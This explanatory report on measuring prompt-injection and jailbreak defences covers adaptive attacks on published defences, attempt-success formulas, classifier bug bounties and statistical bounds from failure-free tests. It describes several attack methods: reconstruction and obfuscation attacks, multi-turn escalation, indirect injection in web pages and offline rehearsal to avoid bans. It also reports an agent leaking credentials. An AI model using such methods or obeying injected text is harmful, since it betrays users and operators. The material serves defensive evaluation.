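| Prompting | Adds instructions or marks untrusted text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Puts a separate detector around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
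| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that injected text should disturb | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 95% |

MetaSecAlign had previously reported a 2% attack success rate on the benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported almost no missed attacks. Secrecy gave MELON only a little protection, because the search succeeded 76% of the time before the attacker received any information about how MELON works.

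These headline rates do not hold for every underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but did not test that. The benchmark's fixed standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who added a worthless filter to this model could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero on that test.

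The filters, which count as detectors here, made attacks harder in some cases but also interfered with legitimate work. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in every scenario without a defence and in 71% of scenarios with PIGuard, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%. Raising PIGuard's threshold to avoid this would probably remove some of the protection too.

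The attackers had favourable conditions. They could see each filter's confidence score, whereas many real attackers would see only whether an attempt worked. They could also make up to 800 queries per scenario, although successful attacks took a median of between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and model. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. The study shows that 12 defences were much weaker than reported, but it does not show that every possible defence will fail.

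People did better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded in 100%, the best individual in 75% and the search in 69%. Most individual submissions failed, however. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, it stopped 99.6% of submissions, but contestants still beat the challenge.

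### Replies and re-evaluations in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences from the same list of 12. When the results of the most successful attack against each defence were averaged, the success rate on a small Qwen model was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from case selection, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

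The same paper is also the most direct reply to the pessimistic results. He and colleagues argue that existing defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, which the attacker can change by rewording it. Their own defence trains the model to check whether its next action serves the user's request, which the attacker does not control. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded at most 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. These are good results, but the developers ran the attacks themselves, and several defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had started with even lower attack success rates.

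A defence can hold up well when what it has to recognise is simple. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learns from its failures and tries to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Finding a secret in an answer is much easier than deciding whether an email contains a malicious instruction, so this result does not apply to detectors generally. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing other controls outside the model, such as rules that limit an agent's actions, against attackers who know the rules, and treats the outcome as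 an open question.

In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from a public human red-teaming contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether the problem was solved, the researchers built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. They ran it on 100 invented scenarios and counted an attack as successful when the target model took a specific action unrelated to the user's request.

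The attacker still succeeded, and every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. These results apply only partly to deployed products, for two reasons. The attacker's goals were harmless actions, which a model may take more readily than dangerous ones. The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so they measured the model's own resistance, not a detector's. When they reviewed earlier work, the only adaptive attacker they could obtain and rerun rarely succeeded, even against older models. Repeating a published attack is little better than running a fixed test once developers can train against it.

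Benchmarks still differ in how much their attackers adapt, so their scores are not directly comparable. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which compares prompt-injection detectors under several kinds of changed data, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and does not adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a test for web-browsing agents that starts with a known injection and, if it fails, revises it based on what the agent did. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also refines its attacks separately for each defence, but stops after ten rounds.

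### When a few attacks do most of the harm

Even a correct miss rate treats every missed attack alike. To account for harm, divide attacks into types and, for each type i, let n be the number of attempts a year, m the miss rate and h the average harm from one missed attack. Then

expected loss per year = Σ nᵢ × mᵢ × hᵢ

An email filter might face a million unwanted messages a year, one in 10,000 of which is a carefully targeted attempt to trick the finance department into paying a false invoice. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the harm figures allow for the many recipients who ignore the messages that reach them.

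| Type | Attempts a year | Miss rate | Missed | Harm per missed message | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 989,900 | 1% | 9,899 | $0.05 | $495 |
| Ordinary phishing | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $500 | $100,000 |
| Invoice fraud | 100 | 20% | 20 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.01% | 10,119 | | $1,100,495 |

Invoice fraud causes 91% of the loss but barely affects the average miss rate. Halving the miss rate for spam lowers the average from 1.01% to 0.52% and saves the company about $250 a year, while halving the miss rate for invoice fraud saves $500,000 and leaves the average at 1.01% after rounding. A vendor that trains its filter to minimise the average will therefore work on spam when it should work on invoice fraud.

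An ordinary test set may not reveal the problem. If testers draw 1,000 attacks in the same proportions as real traffic, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no invoice fraud. To fix this, testers need to collect enough examples of each serious type of attack and report a separate miss rate for each.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast filter for harmful prompts, reports results separately for each type of attack. At its standard threshold, the filter caught all 60 prompts disguised with meaningless characters and all 100 disguised by encoding, but none of the 60 that broke up and restructured the request. If restructured requests made up one attack in 10,000 and the filter caught everything else, its overall detection rate would be 99.99%. At a much lower threshold, the filter caught all three types, probably with more false alarms.

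The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but attackers respond to success. Criminals who find that one invoice in five gets past the filter will send more invoices. A type of attack that makes up one in 10,000 this year may be much more common next year because the detector is bad at catching it.

### Working out a tolerable miss rate

The same formula gives a target for the detector. For a single type of attack, if the organisation can accept an expected loss of at most L a year, then n × m × h must not exceed L, so

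m ≤ L / (n × h)

When every missed attack causes a breach of about the same size, L/h is the number of breaches a year that the organisation can tolerate. Call this number B. The condition becomes

m ≤ B / n

| Attempts a year | One breach a year | One breach in 10 years | One breach in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
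| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

If each missed invoice led to a payment and the company could tolerate one such payment in ten years, the filter could miss at most 1 invoice in 1,000. It misses 1 in 5, which is 200 times that limit. A second check, such as a phone call to the supplier before any large payment, could catch some of the invoices the filter misses.

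The m in this calculation has to be the miss rate for the attacks people will send, including those they have adapted to the detector, not an average from a fixed test set. The target is also an average over time. If breaches occur independently at an average rate of one per decade, there is a 63% chance of at least one in any given decade.

For spam, the average miss rate is a good measure. Each missed message does about the same small amount of harm and the recipient can delete it, so the total loss is roughly a few cents times the number of misses. Users also report the spam they receive, which lets the provider keep measuring the miss rate and correct the filter within days. Spammers adapt, but the only harm until the filter catches up is that users receive more spam.

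Even expected loss can mislead when a breach cannot be undone. Two million missed spam messages a year at $0.05 each cost a company $100,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 million breach has the same expected cost. A company with $10 million in reserves can pay for the spam every year, but a single breach would bankrupt it. It would do better to limit the yearly probability of a breach. If it faces 10,000 attempts a year and wants to keep that probability at 1 in 1,000, its defences can let through at most about 1 attempt in 10 million.

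## How attack success grows with attempts and effort

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again, so the miss rate per attempt understates the chance that the attacker eventually gets through. The gap depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker can make before giving up or losing access. It also depends on whether later tries are more or less likely to succeed than the first.

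### The repeated-attempt formula

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same p and no outcome affects another, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Therefore

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker makes k independent tries, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to k × p while that product is small. Ten tries at 0.1% each therefore give about 1%. The chance then grows more slowly, reaching 50% after about 0.69/p tries. Against a defence that stops 99.9% of attempts, that takes 693 tries. Stopping 99.99% raises the number to about 6,930, which would exhaust a person typing by hand, but a script might finish in an afternoon.

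### Published attempt curves

Some AI developers now use their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model, to report attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests and turns the best attacks into benchmarks. Its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark covers prompt injections and jailbreaks. The newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

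The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the ART benchmark had success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives rates of roughly 0.1% and 5–6% for Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark. The IPI figures are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The table compares all these figures with the formula.

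| Model and benchmark | One try | Tries | Formula predicts | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ART | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

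Every reported rate is below the prediction, but rounding makes some of the gaps too small to interpret. A rate printed as 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the formula predicts between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts. The Opus 4.7 result is therefore consistent with independent attempts. Rounding also explains most of the gap for Opus 5, where the prediction could be as low as 2.2%. It cannot explain the gap between 99% and 63% for Opus 4.5, or between 38% and 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

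### Unequal targets and correlated tries

The formula overestimates success when some targets are harder than others. Suppose half of all targets fall to every attempt and the other half to none. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that ten tries will break 99.9% of targets, but they will break only half. In general, if target i has its own success rate pᵢ, the share of targets broken after k tries is

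average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

The average success rate across targets can never exceed the result of putting the average p into the formula, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises ever more slowly as p increases. Once an attempt on an easy target has succeeded, further attempts on it add nothing.

A simple model with two kinds of target reproduces the Opus 4.5 curve almost exactly. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the model gives an overall success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 34.0% after ten and 63.0% after 100. The model has two adjustable numbers, which guarantee the matches at one and 100 attempts, so only the result for ten attempts tests it. Other mixtures of easy and hard targets would also fit.

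Tests that report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken at least once give better evidence of unequal targets. Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports both figures for coding, computer-use and browser agents. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning. The browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers. All the results below are for models with reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards.

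| Model and task | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 12 of 129 | 9 of 129 |

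In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, an average success rate of 0.54% across 14 scenarios. All the successes came in one scenario, where the rate was 7.5%.

The browser results show why a buyer needs both measures. Attempts against Opus 5 succeeded four times as often as attempts against Sonnet 5, but broke only two more scenarios. Opus 5 is therefore a much easier target for an attacker with one try, but the two models are about equally easy targets for an attacker with ten. Safeguards can also affect the two measures differently. In the computer-use test in Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.5, extra safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts on Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker had broken 12 of 14 scenarios without the safeguards and 13 of 14 with them, a difference that is probably noise.

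Attempts on the same target can also be correlated. An attacker who resends a failed message with a comma moved will probably fail again, because the idea is the same. If all k attempts are effectively the same, the chance of success stays at p however large k is. Successes are correlated too. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into the company's coding agent, and the agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

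An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. In general, the chance of at least one success is one minus the product of (1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Learning makes pⱼ rise. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a possible example. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations, averaging about five prompts, in which the attacker rephrased refused requests or escalated gradually. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversations succeeded. Five independent tries at the single-prompt rate would succeed about 13% of the time.

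Cisco's single-prompt and multi-turn tests are only loosely comparable because they differ in more than the number of prompts. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9% of single prompts succeeded but only 30.9% of conversations did. Extra turns alone cannot explain that drop, since an attacker holding a conversation could always send the single prompt first. Success rates also depend on settings. Conversations succeeded 88.3% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast, and 43.5% after Cisco switched on its reasoning mode. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) says that none of the model cards or public benchmarks that Cisco reviewed reported differences of this kind.

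An indirect injection can also give an attacker many attempts with one message, since an instruction hidden in a popular web page is tried on every agent that reads it. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of compromised agents is two. Correlation between the outcomes does not change that expectation, but if the correlation is strong, the page would usually compromise no agents and occasionally a great many.

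### Comparing models and tests

In the IPI results, attacks succeeded considerably more often against other developers' models than against Anthropic's. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Two less robust variants of GPT-5.6 had higher rates, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.8% for Fable 5. On the older ART benchmark, The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

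Anthropic published the IPI comparison in a launch document for its own product, though it developed the benchmark jointly with Gray Swan, other developers and government institutes in the UK and US. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while competitors' models ran in their public versions, possibly with safeguards that would put Claude at a disadvantage. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks come from a contest against particular models, so they may work better against some models than others. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because contestants had attacked that model.

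Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, provides newer results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of them, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers (Gray Swan, 2026).

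The 63% is for 100 attempts on ART and the 2% is for 15 attempts on IPI, which has different scenarios and attacks, so the drop can't be read as progress over time. Anthropic has retired ART because its models were at or near the maximum score. Even two ART results may not be comparable, since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card charts one version with only indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, on which attacks succeed more often.

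The computer-use tests could suggest the opposite trend. Opus 4.5 with its reasoning mode on resisted every attack, even with 200 attempts per scenario. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, both without safeguards. But Anthropic had announced after Opus 4.5's perfect score that it would develop stronger attacks, so the higher rates may be due more to stronger attacks than to a weaker model. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

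A rate's label can also mislead. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension with new safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be 76%. The true figure is probably lower, for the reasons given above, but it cannot be calculated from the average.

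### Extrapolating beyond the test

Testers can afford hundreds of attempts per target, while a real attacker may make a hundred thousand. An influential method for bridging this gap comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent models thousands of randomly altered copies of a request, with scrambled letters or odd capitalisation, until one worked. They found that the success rate s(N) after N tries roughly followed a power law:

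−ln s(N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. A plot of −ln s(N) against N on log-log axes is a straight line, which the tester can extend to larger N.

The Opus 4.5 figures illustrate the method, although they come from a different kind of attack. Fitting the power law to the rates after one and ten attempts gives a = 3.06 and b = 0.45. The fitted law predicts a 68% success rate after 100 attempts, much closer to the reported 63% than the independence formula's 99%.

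The power law's predictions for larger numbers of attempts are less certain. Fitted to the success rates after ten and 100 attempts, it predicts 82% after 1,000. The model with two kinds of target fits the published figures at least as well but predicts 63%, because it assumes that the remaining targets can never be broken. The data cannot settle which is right. If each attempt on one of those remaining targets had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the curve up to 100 attempts would look almost identical, but 100,000 attempts would break 86% of all targets. The power law assumes that every target will eventually be broken. It also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method, so it cannot predict when someone will find a better one.

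### Limits on the attempt budget

Rate limits and account bans reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate of each. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and independent attempts, an attacker needs about 6,930 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At a limit of 100 attempts a day, that would take about 69 days. The limit gives the operator time to notice the attacker, but the attacker can still succeed.

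Bans can be more effective. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The attacker continues until one of these happens, so

P(success before a ban) = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a p = 0.2% chance of success and a d = 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker makes about 19 attempts on average and has a 4% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. An attacker who can open new accounts can start again after each ban, and 18 accounts would give about an even chance of success. The protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to open an account, for example whether it requires a payment card or proof of identity.

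False alarms limit how strict a ban can be. If a detector wrongly flags 1 request in 2,000 and the operator bans users at the first flag, an honest user who sends 2,000 requests a year has a 63% chance of losing the account within the year. Waiting for several flags in a short period before banning protects honest users but gives attackers more tries.

A ban also doesn't prevent attempts the operator never sees. Someone planning an indirect injection can rehearse on their own copy of the product, where a failed attempt looks like an ordinary web page, and send only the final version to the victim. Attacks can also transfer from one model to another, and Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks partly because they do. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection with each try. This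 argument is reasonable for an attacker working against a live system, but less convincing for one who can buy the same product and practise. The coding test was also less demanding in one respect, because the attacker had trained on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5.

### Effort as the measure

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort for attacks that take days to devise. A skilled attacker may need only a few tries after spending a week working out how a detector behaves, while thousands of useless prompts may come from someone careless. Developers therefore also measure how many hours people spend before they find a serious weakness, often through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

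*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the largest such tests. Anthropic's system guards a chatbot with two detectors. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. To train the detectors, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They translated and paraphrased the examples and disguised some with known jailbreaks.

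The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. One lucky answer would be of limited use to an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon, because they would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The company invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if a grading model found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had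 passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, although nine answered more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a test with easier questions could have had a different outcome.

The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. The researchers estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

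The system that withstood this test was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But that version had a different constitution, covering chemical weapons, and the bounty participants never attacked it, so the 3,000 hours of testing and the 0.38-point increase describe different systems. The evidence for the later version's robustness is an automated test in which it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

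### Cheaper classifiers and more red-teaming

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got around the older design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as computer code, and asks the model to reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in riddles or code words, so a detector that reads only the answer does not flag it. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduce capability less.

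The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair of detectors. To save money, they built a cascade in which a cheap detector screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better, more expensive detector. False alarms at the first stage matter little because they only trigger the second check, but an attack missed there never reaches the better detector.

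In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. Since the chatbot computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then bases its decision on both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

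Participants in the new bounties had to get answers to eight questions. The maximum payment ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and attacks that worked for many questions earned more. For the two cascades, the company also paid 5% extra for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. For these cascades, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail.

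| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of detectors | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the older pair, so the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. That saving is large and easy to verify. The fall in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% suggests, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The 0.05% is the share of real traffic the final system would have refused during a month when it scored requests without blocking them.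 It includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless requests refused may be slightly lower.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weak because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the two-stage cascade, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. Even at the older pair's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The test conditions and the chatbots behind the detectors also changed between systems.

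Discovery times are also mixed. For the older pair, participants found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average. The one attack on the final system took 30 hours, the longest time to a first finding for any of the four systems.

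Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. The paper describes this as finding no universal jailbreak. But a footnote defines universal jailbreaks as strategies that work on a majority of the questions in a field. By that definition, the one high-risk attack, which got answers to six or seven of the eight, would arguably count.

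### What "nobody broke it in N hours" supports

Failed attacks are evidence only about the people who tried, the tools and incentives they had, and the version they attacked. The 1,736 hours are about 43 working weeks for one person. Ten people working full time could match that in about a month, which is within the means of a criminal group or a government.

The total also hides large differences in skill. One participant found the high-risk attack in 30 hours, while the other roughly 1,700 hours produced nothing comparable. If most of those hours came from people who would never have succeeded, more of them would raise the total but add little evidence. An attacker as good as the successful participant might need only a week. A useful report would therefore include the hours for each level of experience and the number of participants at the highest skill level.

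Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. The 2025 programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and most participants could expect nothing. People with rare skills may have had better-paid work. Participants received payment once an answer reached half the unguarded model's detail, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The selection process favoured people with demonstrated ethical judgement, which is sensible for a test about weapons but does not produce a representative sample of attackers.

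Participants may also try to exploit the scoring instead of defeating the defence. In many of the best reports from the 2025 test, participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that gained marks through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. In this respect, the results may overstate the harm an attacker could do.

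Attackers' tools matter at least as much as the hours they spend. No bounty participant found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade and drew detailed answers to every question. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not show that no such attack existed. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems, so people working with such systems are probably a harder test than either alone.

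Independent testers can help because they choose their own methods and have less reason to stop at a reassuring result. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but do not report each tester's results separately, so outsiders cannot compare those results with the bounty's. Such tests are stronger evidence when the testers publish which version they attacked, what access they had, how long they spent and what they found.

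The deployed system can also fail when the detector works. In the 2025 programme, an apparent universal jailbreak in one report came from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the detector had flagged an answer. A test of the detector alone would have missed this error. Hours of testing on one version are also weaker evidence after the developer changes a threshold, retrains a classifier or pairs the detector with a different chatbot.

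A single universal jailbreak disproves the claim that none exists, regardless of how many hours of testing came before. A more careful claim, that finding one takes at least 30 hours of skilled work, would still hold if someone found one after 40. But that claim covers only the first person to find the attack. Once that person posts the prompt online, anyone can copy it in a minute, and protection depends on how quickly the developer notices the leak and blocks the attack.

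## What tests without a failure can show

A detector that catches every attack in a test may still miss some in use. Testing without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as the number of tests grows. Engineers worked out how to calculate the limit decades ago for aircraft and nuclear software. The calculation depends on several conditions that tests of security detectors often don't meet.

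### The bound from a failure-free test

For a detector, a failure is a missed attack. If each of n independent tests has the same probability p of ending in a failure, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n.

When p is large, a long run without a failure is unlikely. At 95% confidence, testers who have seen no failure can rule out every value of p for which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit:

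p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The logarithm of 0.01 is −4.605, so the limit at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n.

If one failure appears, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The limit is then about 4.7/n at 95% confidence and 6.6/n at 99%. The table gives the number of tests needed, rounded to two significant figures.

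| Limit on the failure rate | No failure, 95% | No failure, 99% | One failure, 95% | One failure, 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 | 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 6,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 660,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
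| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 66 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 660 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.6 billion |

At 95% confidence, a single failure raises the number of tests needed by 58%. Testers have to decide in advance how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. If they plan 3,000 tests but would extend the run to 4,700 after one failure, a detector whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance and will pass 7.7% of the time instead of 5%.

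A detector needs to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. It would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time if its true miss rate were 1 in 2,000, and 74% of the time if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

### Six thousand failed emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) discusses a public test run by Fernando Irarrázaval, who gave an AI agent an email address and a file of secrets, then invited strangers to make the agent reveal them. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of instructions, such as never to disclose credentials or run commands because of an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secrets.

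If the attempts were independent, the success rate for emails like these is at most 3/6,000, or 0.05%, at 95% confidence, and at most 0.08% at 99% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in about 1,400 independent tries.

The attempts were probably not independent. Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the 2,000 people in Willison's title had only one distinct idea, the test had 2,000 independent attempts and the limit rises to 0.15%.

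The test conditions also differed from ordinary use because almost every email was an attack. After a few hundred emails, the agent began skipping messages because they looked like prompt injections. Around the 500th, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent that reads mostly genuine mail would have less reason to be suspicious.

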